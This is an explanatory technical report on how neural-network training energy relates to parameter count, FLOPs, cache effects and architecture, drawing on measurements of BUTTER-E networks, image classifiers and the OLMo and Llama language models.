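The saving from extra size depends on when training stops. Developers get it only if they stop at the target loss, whereas the runs themselves continued for all 3,000 epochs. Over a fixed number of epochs, a smaller network has no such disadvantage. The saving also depends on the optimiser, the rule for updating parameters. Nearly all the experiments in the 2022 study's main comparison used Adam. With plain stochastic gradient descent, an older and simpler rule, the number of epochs needed fell less as already large networks grew, so the saving would probably be smaller.

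Finding the most efficient network size also takes energy. In slides for an electric-power conference, before the watt-meter analysis appeared, Tripp, Bensen and colleagues (2022) estimated that a developer who tried successively larger networks would use about twice the minimum energy. They also estimated that the most efficient network was at most four times the size of the smallest one that could reach the target, and warned that heavily oversized networks could waste several orders of magnitude more energy. The later measurements give a reason to avoid the very smallest networks, but not to choose very large ones.

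### The energy model

Tripp and colleagues also fitted a formula for predicting energy from a network's design and the server's caches. For one forward or backward pass over a batch, it is

E = k_p + k_o·F + k_d·L + Σ (a + m·s)

The first term is a fixed amount of energy per pass. F, the number of FLOPs, is multiplied by the energy per FLOP, and L, the number of layers, by the energy per layer. The sum covers the sets of data that the pass needs, such as the parameters, layer outputs and training examples. For each set, s is its size in bytes, a is the energy needed to start the transfer and m is the energy per byte. Both a and m depend on whether the data are in a cache or in main memory. The energy of a whole run is the sum over all its passes, including the tests after each epoch, plus a fixed amount for the run.

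The average error was about 2.7% for GPU runs and 20% for the others. Tripp and colleagues calculated these errors on the same experiments they used to fit the formula, so errors on new networks could be larger. The GPU error is also low partly because GPU runs use a large fixed amount of energy, which is easy to predict. In the GPU fit, energy use barely rose with the number of bytes read from the cache but did rise with the number read from main memory, which matches the flat and rising parts of the curve.

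The printed energy figures need checking before reuse. The paper gives 3,080 J as the fixed energy use of one GPU pass. Over 3,000 epochs, that would come to about 28 MJ even for the smallest dataset, more than any run in the study used. The figure makes more sense in millijoules.

Tripp and colleagues concluded from the fit that the number of operations plays only a minor role in energy use. The experiment could not fully test this, because every batch had 256 examples. With a fixed batch size, the amount of arithmetic and the bytes of parameters moved rise together as a fully connected network grows, so it is hard to tell which one uses the energy.

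Other measurements suggest that whether arithmetic or data movement uses more energy depends on the network. *Pagoda* (2025) reports that in training tests on small, low-power GPUs, ResNet and the language model BERT used most of their energy for arithmetic. The image networks MobileNet and YOLO used most of theirs to move data, as did an LSTM, an older design for sequences.

### Limits and later work

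Fixed overhead can account for most of the energy used in a short run. The paper puts the overhead of a GPU run at 27.2 kJ over 656 seconds, but an idle GPU server would use about 245 kJ in that time. The fitted formula gives 272 kJ, so the smaller figure probably has a misplaced decimal point. The wine dataset has about 3,900 training examples, and at 9.47 mJ each, 3,000 epochs use 111 kJ, less than half of the 272 kJ overhead. If Tripp and colleagues subtracted only 27.2 kJ from each GPU run, their figures per example still include some of the overhead and overstate the energy use of small networks.

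Huber and colleagues saw a similar effect with ResNet-50. The server's CPUs used 49% of the energy with one GPU and 27% with four, because the same CPUs then served more GPUs and training finished sooner.

The networks in BUTTER-E are also tiny by current standards. Olmo 3 7B has about 200 times as many parameters as the largest BUTTER-E network, and its pretraining used more than 50,000 times as much energy as the most energy-intensive BUTTER-E run. The V100 is several GPU generations old. The A100 has 40 MB of shared cache, enough for about 10 million parameters at 4 bytes each, so any bend the cache causes should come at a larger size on newer chips. A model with billions of parameters is still far too large to fit in the cache.

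Caches do affect the energy use of such models in other ways. Karfakis and colleagues built a model that follows data through each level of memory, and compared it with hardware counters on the A100. Its predictions of traffic to main memory were off by 5.3% on average, but by 263% when they left out the shared cache. It predicted the energy of A100 training runs to within 4.4% on one GPU and 3.0% on several, without any fitting to language-model runs. These results confirm that memory traffic matters, but the model also counts energy for every operation, and large sets of parameters overflow the cache whatever the developer does. The advice to match a network's total size to a cache is therefore of little use for large language models.

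BUTTER-E includes no convolutional networks, the usual design for images, and no transformers. *The Energy Consumption of Transformer Fine-Tuning* (2026) extends the general approach to transformers, dividing the energy of each training step into arithmetic, memory traffic and fixed overheads. It also reports that how the work is split across GPUs affects energy use in ways that arithmetic and memory traffic do not explain. BUTTER-E did not vary the number of GPUs or how they shared the work.

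Tripp and colleagues proposed that a group of cache-sized networks might use much less energy than one large network with the same total number of parameters, but they did not test it. The laboratory's manual, published later in 2024, cites their paper for the stronger claim that such groups often outperform a single large model. None of these later studies repeats the energy-to-loss comparison on newer GPUs or on transformers.

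## Convolutional networks and image models

In the fully connected networks of BUTTER-E, each parameter takes part in one multiplication per example in the forward pass, so the parameter count also measures the amount of arithmetic. But image models use each parameter many times on the same image, and the number of times depends on the network's design and the image size. Two image models with equal parameter counts can therefore need very different amounts of energy to train.

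A convolutional network is named for its main type of layer, which applies small filters, often 3 by 3 pixels. The network places a filter over one spot in the image, multiplies the values underneath by the filter's parameters, or weights, and adds up the products to get one number. It then repeats the calculation with the same weights across the rest of the image. An edge looks much the same anywhere in a photograph, so one filter can detect edges everywhere. Each filter's results form a grid called a feature map, and the next layer applies its own filters to all of these maps.

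Take a layer that receives 64 maps and produces 64 new ones. For each new map it needs a 3 × 3 set of weights for every map it receives, so it has

3 × 3 × 64 × 64 = 36,864 weights

The layer uses all of these weights at every position. Maps of 56 × 56 have 3,136 positions, and maps of 7 × 7 have 49:

36,864 × 3,136 = 115.6 million multiplications

36,864 × 49 = 1.8 million multiplications

A convolutional layer has the same number of parameters whatever the size of the feature maps it processes, but maps with 64 times as many positions need 64 times as much arithmetic. So doubling the height and width of an image quadruples the layer's arithmetic.

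Fully connected layers, which many older image networks have at the end, have many parameters but do relatively few multiplications. In VGG-16, a 2014 network from Oxford, the convolutional part outputs 512 maps of 7 × 7, or 25,088 numbers, and the first fully connected layer connects each number to 4,096 units. That layer has 102.8 million parameters, about three quarters of the network's total, but does less than 1% of its multiplications.

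### Parameters and arithmetic in four networks

The table compares four well-known image classifiers on 224 × 224 pixel images. Its operation counts are in multiply-adds, each a multiplication followed by an addition. Some authors count a multiply-add as one FLOP and others as two, so published FLOP counts for the same network can differ by a factor of two.

| Network | Parameters (millions) | Multiply-adds per image (billions) | Average uses of each parameter |
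|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet (2012) | 61.1 | 0.71 | 12 |
| VGG-16 (2014) | 138.4 | 15.5 | 112 |
| ResNet-50 (2015) | 25.6 | 4.1 | 160 |
| EfficientNet-B0 (2019) | 5.3 | 0.39 | 74 |

The figures for AlexNet and EfficientNet-B0 come from the documentation of PyTorch, a software library for neural networks, and those for VGG-16 come from the *Model Zoo* of OpenMMLab, another software project. Counts for ResNet-50 vary slightly with the version. Del Rey and colleagues give 2.53 billion FLOPs for images of 128 × 128 pixels, counting multiplications and additions separately, which scales to 3.9 billion multiply-adds at 224 × 224.

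AlexNet has 2.4 times as many parameters as ResNet-50 but does about a sixth of the arithmetic. Networks of nearly equal size can also differ widely in how much arithmetic they do. PyTorch lists EfficientNet-B1 with 7.8 million parameters and 0.69 billion multiply-adds, and DenseNet-121 with 8.0 million parameters and 2.83 billion multiply-adds, about four times as many.

### The Efficiency Misnomer

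Parameter count and computation can also diverge in designs other than convolution. In *The Efficiency Misnomer*, Dehghani, Arnab and colleagues (2021) compared the most commonly reported measures of efficiency (parameters, FLOPs and speed) and found that they can rank the same models differently. Reporting only one may therefore unintentionally misrepresent a model's efficiency. They judged parameter count the most problematic to use alone.

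An ordinary transformer has separate weights for each layer, while the Universal Transformer applies one set of weights repeatedly. A 12-layer network that shares its weights has about a twelfth of the usual layer parameters but still does the arithmetic of 12 layers. Training it also takes about as much memory for layer outputs as training an ordinary 12-layer network, because the backward pass needs the outputs of every layer. The Universal Transformer therefore looks good on a plot of quality against parameters and much worse on a plot of quality against FLOPs. Mixture-of-experts models, by contrast, have many parameters but do little arithmetic per token.

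Vision transformers are a clearer case. They cut an image into square patches, treat each patch as a token and apply the same weights to every token. Smaller patches produce more tokens, which require more arithmetic with almost the same number of weights. Dehghani and colleagues list four versions of one model, ViT-Base, that differ only in patch width.

| Model | Patch width | Tokens per image | Parameters (millions) | Multiply-adds (billions) | Milliseconds per image |
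|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/8 | 8 | 785 | 86.5 | 78.54 | 7.17 |
| ViT-B/16 | 16 | 197 | 86.6 | 17.63 | 1.30 |
| ViT-B/32 | 32 | 50 | 88.2 | 4.42 | 0.39 |
| ViT-B/64 | 64 | 17 | 95.3 | 0.93 | 0.11 |

The models with more parameters do less arithmetic here, and the largest does about 1/84 as much as the smallest. It has more parameters because its first layer, which turns the pixels of a patch into a token, needs weights for every pixel in the patch.

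FLOPs can also be a misleading measure of efficiency. Dehghani and colleagues enlarged a small vision transformer in two ways, by adding layers and by widening the existing ones. A 48-layer version and a wide 12-layer version had 93 million and 102 million parameters and almost the same number of operations, 4.43 billion and 4.44 billion. But the deep one took 0.64 milliseconds per image and the wide one took 0.35, because layers have to run one after another, while the multiplications inside a wide layer can run at the same time. The deep version was more accurate (61.8% against 58.3%), so which one looks more efficient depends on whether the comparison uses FLOPs or time.

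All of these times are for running trained models on Google's AI chips. Dehghani and colleagues did not measure energy, which depends on power as well as time.

### Measured training energy

Cortes, Juiz and Bermejo (2026), in *Energy Variation in Training Modern Computer Vision Architectures*, trained seven image networks under identical conditions, each for 40 epochs on the same 10,000 ImageNet photographs, with the same batch size, on two NVIDIA P100 GPUs. They measured energy with the GPUs' sensors, so the figures exclude the rest of the server. The table lists the networks from smallest to largest, and its FLOPs count multiplications and additions separately.

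| Network | Parameters (millions) | FLOPs per image (billions) | Training energy (kWh) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV3-Small | 2.5 | 0.113 | 0.137 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 5.3 | 0.772 | 0.457 |
| MobileNetV3-Large | 5.5 | 0.433 | 0.287 |
| EfficientNet-B1 | 7.8 | 1.139 | 0.611 |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny | 28.6 | 8.911 | 2.579 |
| ViT-B/16 | 86.6 | 33.701 | 3.026 |
| ViT-B/32 | 88.2 | 8.727 | 0.833 |

Ranking the models by parameter count puts 18 of the 21 possible pairs in the right order of energy use. Two of the three errors are large, because ViT-B/32 has the most parameters but used less than a third of the energy of either ViT-B/16 or ConvNeXt-Tiny. Ranking by FLOPs puts all 21 pairs in the right order.

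FLOPs do much worse at predicting how much two networks differ in energy use. ConvNeXt-Tiny and ViT-B/32 differ by 2% in FLOPs, but ConvNeXt-Tiny used 3.1 times as much energy. Cortes and colleagues attribute this to its depthwise convolutions, in which each filter covers one feature map instead of all of them. These need little arithmetic for the amount of data they fetch from memory, so the GPU spends much of its time waiting for data. The gap may be smaller on newer GPUs, which have faster memory.

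The GPUs probably also had to wait for data when training the smallest networks in the table. MobileNetV3-Small processed only about 100 images a second, and the two GPUs together averaged 128 W, compared with 333 W for ViT-B/16. This would help explain why a 300-fold range in FLOPs produced only a 22-fold range in energy. Cortes and colleagues ran each network once, so small differences mean little. Their accuracy figures are harder to trust. They report that EfficientNet-B0's top five guesses included the right answer 97.15% of the time, while PyTorch lists 93.5% for a version trained on the full ImageNet, which has over a hundred times as many photographs.

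*How to use model architecture and training environment*, a preprint by del Rey and colleagues, describes an experiment with more repetitions, with 30 runs planned for each network on each machine. They trained networks, already pretrained on other images, to tell whether a chessboard square was empty, and used software to record the energy of the GPU and memory. On a server with an RTX 3090 GPU, VGG-16 used a median of 0.39 J per image and MobileNet V2 used 0.14 J, about 64% less. The F1 score, which combines missed detections and false alarms into a number between 0 and 1, fell only from 0.99 to 0.97. The preprint reports a saving of up to 65% for a loss of no more than 2%.

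On a desktop computer with a smaller GPU, the same switch saved 81%. The journal version of the study, *Estimating Deep Learning energy consumption based on model architecture and training environment* (del Rey, Cruz and colleagues, 2027), repeated this figure. However, an empty chessboard square is easy to recognise, and accuracy would probably fall more on a harder task.

MobileNet V2 had the fewest parameters of the five networks Del Rey and colleagues compared. VGG-16 used the most energy on both machines, although it had fewer parameters than ResNet-50 (26.2 million) or Xception (23.0 million). They had replaced VGG-16's fully connected layers, which cut its parameters from 138 million to 14.7 million but removed almost none of its arithmetic.

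### FLOPs as a rival proxy

Del Rey and colleagues concluded in the preprint that FLOPs are not a good proxy for energy either. On the server, Xception needed eight times as many FLOPs as NASNet Mobile but used the same energy, because its faster image processing offset its higher power draw. ResNet-50 used less energy than NASNet Mobile, despite needing nearly seven times as many FLOPs.

FLOPs are better for ranking networks by energy use than for estimating how much they use. On the desktop, energy rose with FLOPs across all five networks. On the server, del Rey and colleagues found a strong rank correlation of between 0.70 and 0.89, where 1 means an identical order. But FLOPs were a poor guide to the size of the differences. VGG-16 needs 53 times as many FLOPs as MobileNet V2 but used only 2.8 times as much energy on the server and 5.2 times as much on the desktop. The server's GPU was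 busy 90% of the time with VGG-16 and 23% of the time with MobileNet V2, and it still drew power while idle.

Xu, Martínez-Fernández and colleagues (2023), in *Energy Efficiency of Training Neural Network Architectures*, used a watt-meter and found a case in which FLOPs also fail to rank networks correctly by energy use. They adapted three existing networks to two sets of small images, CIFAR-10 (animals and vehicles) and MNIST (handwritten digits), by keeping the convolutional layers fixed and training only new fully connected layers on top. The meter covered a whole server with eight V100 GPUs, and the table gives the median of three runs.

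| Images | Network | Parameters (millions) | FLOPs per batch (billions) | Metered energy (kWh) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | VGG-16 | 33.6 | 21.3 | 1.48 |
| CIFAR-10 | VGG-19 | 38.9 | 26.7 | 1.73 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-50 | 48.8 | 6.7 | 1.70 |
| MNIST | VGG-16 | 33.6 | 46.3 | 2.25 |
| MNIST | VGG-19 | 38.9 | 58.6 | 2.54 |
| MNIST | ResNet-50 | 73.9 | 16.3 | 3.03 |

ResNet-50 needed about a third of the FLOPs of VGG-16 but used 15% more energy on CIFAR-10 and 35% more on MNIST. Xu and colleagues attribute the energy differences mainly to the number of parameters in training, since more parameters make training take longer. The small images probably contributed too. ResNet-50 has 50 layers, and on a 32 × 32 pixel image each layer does so little arithmetic that fixed overhead can outweigh it, as it probably did in the smallest BUTTER-E networks.

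Parameter count predicts energy use better than FLOPs here, but only if the parameters are counted in the adapted networks. The published ResNet-50 has 25.6 million parameters and the published VGG-16 has 138.4 million, which would suggest that ResNet-50 uses much less energy. ResNet-50 also learned poorly in this set-up. In separate runs on a single GPU, it reached 10% to 30% accuracy on CIFAR-10 (guessing would give 10%), while VGG-16 reached about 62%.

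In the same experiment, CodeCarbon's readings were 42–46% below the meter's. Fischer found a smaller shortfall of 20–30%, so the correction needed seems to depend on the machine. CodeCarbon still ranked the six set-ups in nearly the same order as the meter.

Yang, Adámek and Armour (2024), in *Double-Exponential Increases in Inference Energy*, measured the energy used to run 1,200 trained image classifiers. They did not measure training energy, but the amount of arithmetic per image affects both. The correlation with energy per image was 0.66 for parameters, 0.87 for FLOPs and 0.90 for activations, the count of numbers that the layers output. A straight-line fit on parameters therefore accounts for 43% of the variation in energy, compared with 75% for FLOPs and 81% for activations. Activations may correlate best because the GPU has to move all of those numbers to and from memory.

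Henderson and colleagues had earlier found no strong correlation between energy and either parameters or FLOPs. Yang and colleagues reply that Henderson's team ran the networks on one image at a time, which leaves a modern GPU mostly idle and makes large networks look better than they should. Yang's team instead used the most efficient batch size for each network. Even so, they found that energy can't be calculated reliably from FLOPs alone. Dividing a network's FLOPs by the GPU's top speed and multiplying by its rated power underestimated energy by a factor of about three on average and almost 40 in the worst cases.

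### Layer types and tuning

Total FLOPs also don't show which parts of a network use the energy. For *Uncovering Energy-Efficient Practices in Deep Learning Training*, Yarally, Cruz and colleagues (2023) built simple image networks and varied the number of layers of each type. They did 3,072 training runs on one consumer GPU, read its power sensor ten times a second and subtracted the energy it used when idle.

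Increasing the number of convolutional layers from one to four raised training energy by 95% on FashionMNIST, a dataset of small images of clothing, and by 66% on CIFAR-10. Increasing the number of fully connected layers from three to seven raised it by only 5% and 7%, respectively. Each convolutional layer came with a pooling step that shrinks the feature maps, so the extra layers could have lowered the parameter count by leaving fewer inputs for the first fully connected layer.

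Adding convolutional layers improved accuracy much more on CIFAR-10 than on FashionMNIST. On FashionMNIST, the networks with one convolutional layer used 857 J and averaged 86.4% accuracy, while those with four used 1,674 J and averaged 87.2%. On CIFAR-10, the extra layers raised energy use from 2,758 J to 4,588 J and average accuracy from 57.2% to 63.9%. Yarally and colleagues consider the gain on FashionMNIST too small to justify doubling the energy, but acknowledge that the CIFAR-10 result is less clear.

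Yarally and colleagues also examined the search for good training settings, such as the learning rate, which controls how far each update shifts the parameters. This search is part of the H in the cost formula of Schwartz and colleagues, and it multiplies the energy used by a network of any size. Grid search picks from a fixed list of combinations, random search picks at random, and Bayesian optimisation uses earlier results to predict which settings to try next. Each method got 64 tries on three networks and two datasets, and each try was repeated eight times. Bayesian optimisation usually found the most accurate settings and stopped improving after about 27 tries on average. Stopping there would have saved 58% of the training runs, which is similar to the saving del Rey and colleagues got on the server by replacing VGG-16 with MobileNet V2.

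### Networks of one family

Parameter count fails mostly when it is used to compare networks of different designs. Dehghani and colleagues accept that, among variants of one family, most measures of cost rise together and a single one may be enough. For example, ResNet-50, ResNet-101 and ResNet-152 repeat the same kinds of block to different depths. They have 25.6, 44.5 and 60.2 million parameters and need about 4.1, 7.8 and 11.5 billion multiply-adds to process an image of 224 × 224 pixels, so the smallest should use the least energy per image.

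The training studies include a few pairs of networks from other families that test this. The table shows how much each quantity changes from the first network in each pair to the second.

| Pair | Parameters | FLOPs | Training energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV3-Small to Large (Cortes and colleagues) | × 2.16 | × 3.83 | × 2.09 |
| EfficientNet-B0 to B1 (Cortes and colleagues) | × 1.47 | × 1.48 | × 1.34 |
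| VGG-16 to VGG-19, CIFAR-10 (Xu and colleagues) | × 1.16 | × 1.25 | × 1.17 |
| VGG-16 to VGG-19, MNIST (Xu and colleagues) | × 1.16 | × 1.27 | × 1.13 |
| ViT-B/32 to ViT-B/16 (Cortes and colleagues) | × 0.98 | × 3.86 | × 3.63 |

In each of the first four rows, the larger network uses more energy, and energy grows in proportion to parameter count to within about 10%. FLOPs track energy less closely in the MobileNet row, though waiting for data probably raised the smaller network's energy. The evidence is thin, since no pair differs by much more than a factor of two. Measurement noise can also hide the differences between neighbouring networks. When Xu and colleagues used CodeCarbon on single GPUs in three cloud locations, VGG-19 appeared to use less energy than VGG-16 on CIFAR-10 in two of them.

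Arithmetic does not necessarily grow in proportion to size either. According to the *Model Zoo*, VGG-19 has only 8% more parameters than VGG-11 but does 2.6 times as many multiply-adds. All the VGG networks have the same very large fully connected layers, and the extra convolutional layers in the deeper versions add few parameters but much more arithmetic. Ranking the VGG networks by size also ranks them correctly by arithmetic, but scaling up VGG-11's footprint by parameter count would probably give far too low a figure for VGG-19.

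The last row of the table shows that a family has to be defined narrowly. ViT-B/32 and ViT-B/16 share the ViT-B name, have the same depth and width, and trained on images of the same size, but their different patch widths were enough to reverse the ranking. The image size must also be the same. Del Rey and colleagues trained new top layers on Inception V3, another convolutional network, and found that images of 224 × 224 pixels took nearly four times as much energy as images of 75 × 75. Input size accounted for about 95% of the variation in energy per image in that experiment, and batch size for about 3%.

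## One family of language models from 20 million to 32 billion parameters

Among image networks, size tracked training energy only within a narrow family trained on the same kind of input. The OLMo language models come close to meeting that condition. The Allen Institute for AI trained all of them, they range from 20 million to 32 billion parameters, and their energy figures are unusually detailed.

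All of the models are transformers, which pass a sequence of tokens through a stack of similar layers. In each layer, a token first takes in information from earlier tokens (a step called attention) and then goes through a small fully connected network. An ordinary transformer uses all of its parameters on every token, and developers enlarge it mainly by widening its layers or adding more.

### Energy per trillion tokens

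Morrison and colleagues (2025) reported the electricity used by each final training run. They logged GPU power in one server several times a second, scaled it up to all the servers in the run and multiplied by the data centre's PUE. Dividing by the amount of training text gives energy per trillion tokens, so runs on different amounts of text can be compared. The last column of the table divides this figure by billions of parameters, and would be the same in every row if energy per token were exactly proportional to model size.

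| Model | Parameters | Tokens (trillions) | Energy (MWh) | MWh per trillion tokens | MWh per trillion tokens, per billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 20M | 20 million | 1.7 | 0.8 | 0.47 | 24 |
| OLMo 60M | 60 million | 1.7 | 1.2 | 0.71 | 12 |
| OLMo 150M | 150 million | 1.7 | 2.4 | 1.4 | 9.4 |
| OLMo 300M | 300 million | 1.7 | 5 | 2.9 | 9.8 |
| OLMo 700M | 700 million | 1.7 | 8 | 4.7 | 6.7 |
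| OLMo 1B | 1.2 billion | 3 | 30 | 10 | 8.3 |
| OLMoE | 1 billion active, 7 billion total | 5 | 54 | 10.8 | 10.8 (active) |
| OLMo 7B, mid-2024 | 7 billion | 3 | 95 | 32 | 4.5 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 7 billion | 4 | 157 | 39 | 5.6 |
| OLMo 2 13B | 13 billion | 5.6 | 288 (printed as 230) | 51 | 4.0 |

These figures cover the GPUs and the building, but not the rest of each server. The sizes in the models' names are rounded. For example, OLMo 1B has 1.2 billion parameters according to *Dolma* (2024), the paper on its training data. Morrison and colleagues say the 7B models trained on 2, 3 and 4 trillion tokens, but they match only the 4 trillion to a specific model, OLMo 2 7B. The 3 trillion for the mid-2024 model is therefore an inference.

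The energy figure for the 13B model, 288 MWh, is a correction. Morrison and colleagues give 230 MWh in both the preprint and the version published at the ICLR conference in 2025, but the same table row lists 101 tonnes of carbon and 892,000 litres of water. They assumed 0.351 kg of carbon and 3.1 litres of water per kWh for this model's data centre in Iowa, and at those rates both numbers correspond to 288 MWh.

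The model's technical report, *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (Walsh, Soldaini and colleagues, 2025), gives a GPU energy of 257 MWh and a PUE of 1.12. Multiplying the two gives 288 MWh and dividing the energy by the PUE gives 230 MWh, so the printed figure probably comes from dividing by mistake. The total for all final runs in the paper that printed it, 913 MWh, includes the error and should be about 971 MWh.

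With the printed figure, the 13B model would have used only 5% more energy per token than OLMo 2 7B. With the corrected figure, it used 31% more, or 40% more counting only the GPUs. The gap is smaller when data-centre overhead is included because the Iowa data centre has a lower PUE. Even 40% is well below the 86% difference in parameters. The comparison is imprecise because the calculation assigns each model to one cluster, although each trained on both, the 7B model mostly in Texas and the 13B model mostly in Iowa.

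### Below a billion parameters

The five smallest models make a better comparison because they all trained on 1.7 trillion tokens. The largest has 35 times as many parameters as the smallest and used 10 times as much energy (8 MWh compared with 0.8 MWh), an average increase of about 57% for each doubling in size. Tripling the size from 20 million to 60 million parameters raised energy use by half, while doubling it from 150 million to 300 million roughly doubled energy use. Morrison and colleagues rounded these figures to one or two digits, so the differences between steps may mean little.

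Most of the pattern fits a fixed amount of energy plus an amount proportional to model size. A straight line through the smallest and largest of the five models gives, per trillion tokens, 0.35 MWh for any model plus 6.2 MWh for each billion parameters. It predicts 0.72 MWh for the 60-million-parameter model, which used 0.71, and 1.3 MWh for the 150-million one, which used 1.4, but it is about a quarter too low for the 300-million one. If the line is roughly right, about three quarters of the energy for the 20-million model went to work that did not depend on its size, as probably happened with the smallest BUTTER-E networks. The line does not extend to much larger models. It predicts 81 MWh per trillion tokens for the 13B model, which used 51.

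Morrison and colleagues reported that training cost rose linearly with parameter count across their models. Total energy came fairly close to that, as the 13B model has 650 times as many parameters as the smallest model and used 360 times as much energy. But it also trained on 3.3 times as much text, so it used only about 110 times as much energy per token. The trend looks nearly linear because the larger models trained on more text, which partly offset the slower growth in energy per token. If energy per token were proportional to size, the 13B model's figure would imply 0.08 MWh per trillion tokens for the 20-million-parameter model, about a sixth of what it actually used.

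### Models with 7 billion parameters

The 2025 paper lists five ordinary models with 7 billion parameters, whose training energy ranged from 67 MWh for an unreleased model to 157 MWh for OLMo 2 7B. Differences in the amount of training text explain only part of this range, because energy per token also varied.

The two original OLMo 7B models used the most energy per token. *OLMo* (2024) reports that they trained on at least 2 trillion tokens each and used 239 MWh in total. The 2025 paper adds 10% for the data centres and lists 149 and 114 MWh for the two models. That comes to at most 75 and 57 MWh per trillion tokens, roughly twice the 32 MWh of the mid-2024 model. The two original models trained on different machines from the later one, which probably explains much of the gap.

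The two runs differed far more in emissions than in energy use. The 149 MWh run used LUMI, a supercomputer powered entirely by hydroelectricity, and emitted about 3.5 tonnes even under the less favourable assumption about hydropower, while the other run emitted 70 tonnes.

OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model with 7 billion parameters, of which 1 billion are active. It used 10.8 MWh per trillion tokens, close to the 10 MWh of OLMo 1B and far below the 39 MWh of OLMo 2 7B. Morrison and colleagues attribute the small difference from OLMo 1B to routing, the extra computation that decides which sub-networks each token passes through. An energy estimate based on OLMoE's total parameters would be about three times too high. Its whole training run used 54 MWh, compared with 30 MWh for OLMo 1B, mainly because it trained on 5 trillion tokens instead of 3 trillion.

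### Olmo 3 at 7 and 32 billion parameters

The 7B and 32B versions of Olmo 3 allow a closer comparison because both were trained in the same Texas data centre, on the same type of GPU and on nearly the same amount of text. In 2026, Morrison and colleagues reported that pretraining took 304 MWh for the 7B model and 1,423 MWh for the 32B model. The larger model has 4.6 times as many parameters and used 4.7 times as much energy.

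The 2026 paper multiplies GPU energy by 1.74 for server overhead and the 2025 paper does not, so these figures need converting before they are compared with the 2025 table. Dividing by 1.74 gives 175 MWh and 818 MWh. After the conversion, Olmo 3 7B used 25% less energy per token than OLMo 2 7B; without it, Olmo 3 7B would appear to have used 31% more. The ratio between the two Olmo 3 models stays the same.

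| | Olmo 3 7B | Olmo 3 32B | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters (billions) | 7 | 32 | 4.6 |
| Training text (trillion tokens) | 5.93 | 5.5 | 0.93 |
| GPU-hours | 234,475 | 1,050,287 | 4.5 |
| Average power per GPU (W) | 621 | 649 | 1.04 |
| Energy with server overhead (MWh) | 304 | 1,423 | 4.7 |
| Energy without server overhead (MWh) | 175 | 818 | 4.7 |
| MWh per trillion tokens, without server overhead | 29 | 149 | 5.0 |

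The 2026 paper lists a rounded 6 trillion tokens for both models. Their technical report, *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025), gives 5.93 trillion for the 7B model and 5.5 trillion for the 32B model, the point at which its training was stopped. The larger model therefore used 5.0 times as much energy per token.

The close match between size and energy is partly coincidental. Late in pretraining, each GPU processed 7,700 tokens a second for the 7B model and 1,960 for the 32B model. At those speeds, the larger model needs 3.9 times as many GPU-hours per token, and because it also draws slightly more power, it uses 4.1 times the energy per token.

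Both runs were slower than this on average. The 7B model used about 10% more GPU-hours than it would have at its late speed, and the 32B model about 35% more. Ettinger and colleagues say the time for the 32B run includes restarts after crashes and other engineering problems, and that they made some speed improvements while runs were under way. Energy per token grew a little more than model size in practice, but would have grown a little less if both runs had kept to their best speed.

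Excluding server overhead, Olmo 3 used 4.2 MWh per trillion tokens per billion parameters at 7B and 4.6 MWh at 32B. In the 2025 table, dense models (those that use every parameter on every token) with at least 7 billion parameters used 4.0 to 5.6 MWh. These rates could be used to estimate the training energy of another recent OLMo model of this size to within perhaps 30%, given the amount of training text and similar hardware. For the smallest models, the same rates would give estimates several times too low.

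### Why small transformers use more energy per parameter

Attention probably explains some of the difference. The rule of six FLOPs per parameter leaves out the arithmetic each token needs to compare itself with the earlier tokens in its window. A common formula puts this extra arithmetic at

12 × layers × width × window length

Attention's FLOPs per token grow in proportion to the model's width, the number of values that represent each token inside the model. The number of parameters in the layers grows with the square of width, so attention is a larger share of the work in a narrow model.

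Olmo 3 7B has 32 layers with a width of 4,096, and Olmo 3 32B has 64 layers with a width of 5,120. The attention window is 4,096 tokens in three quarters of the layers and up to 8,192 in the rest. Attention therefore adds about 19% to the count of six FLOPs per parameter per token for the 7B model and 10% for the 32B model. In a transformer with a width of 256 and a window of 2,048 tokens, attention would add more FLOPs than the layers' parameters account for.

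GPUs also spend time waiting, and some of the waits do not depend on model size. Walsh and colleagues describe how training software can hold up the GPUs while it records measurements or saves copies of the model. Python, the programming language they used, also clears unused memory from time to time. Thousands of processes have to move through each training step together, so if they clear their memory at different moments, the slowest holds up the rest. In a test with two 1B models on eight servers each, training was faster and steadier when every process cleared its memory at the same time.

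With the same batch size, a small model finishes each training step faster, so a delay of fixed length takes up a larger share of the run. GPUs still draw power while they wait. In the OLMo 2 7B run, they drew over 600 W during training and just over 100 W while the software saved a copy of the model.

Models with billions of parameters keep the GPUs about equally busy. Ettinger and colleagues report that Olmo 3 7B reached about 43% of the GPUs' peak speed and Olmo 3 32B about 41%. At similar shares of peak speed, the time per token depends mostly on the amount of arithmetic, which at this scale is roughly proportional to model size. Morrison and colleagues did not publish GPU-hours or power for each of the small models, so it is unclear how much of those models' extra energy comes from attention and how much from GPUs waiting.

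### Ranking by size

Every dense model in the family, including both Olmo 3 versions, used more total energy than all the smaller dense models. This held partly because the Allen Institute never trained a small model on vastly more text than a large one. OLMo 1B used 10 MWh per trillion tokens, so training it on 16 trillion tokens would have used about as much energy as training OLMo 2 7B on 4 trillion. Olmo 3 7B was trained on more text than OLMo 2 13B, and at 29 MWh per trillion tokens, it would have matched the larger model's 288 MWh after just under 10 trillion.

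## Llama models: training data and mixture-of-experts designs

The environmental impact of training the dense OLMo models rose with their size, partly because the Allen Institute never trained a small model on vastly more text than a large one. Meta did so with its Llama models. It estimates that training Llama 2 13B, a 13-billion-parameter model from 2023, emitted 62 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent, and that training Llama 3.1 8B, an 8-billion-parameter model from 2024, emitted 420 tonnes. Training the smaller model emitted almost seven times as much, mainly because Meta trained it on 15 trillion tokens instead of 2 trillion.

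### Six FLOPs per parameter per token

Multiplying six FLOPs per parameter per token by a model's size and the length of its training text gives the compute for the whole run:

training compute (FLOPs) ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, used the six-operation estimate to compare training runs of very different sizes. Two of the six operations come from the forward pass, in which the processor multiplies the parameter by an incoming number and adds the product to a running total. *CWM* (2025), a paper from Meta, explains that the backward pass takes about four because the processor has to calculate how the error depends on each parameter and on each incoming number, and the layer below needs the second result for its own update.

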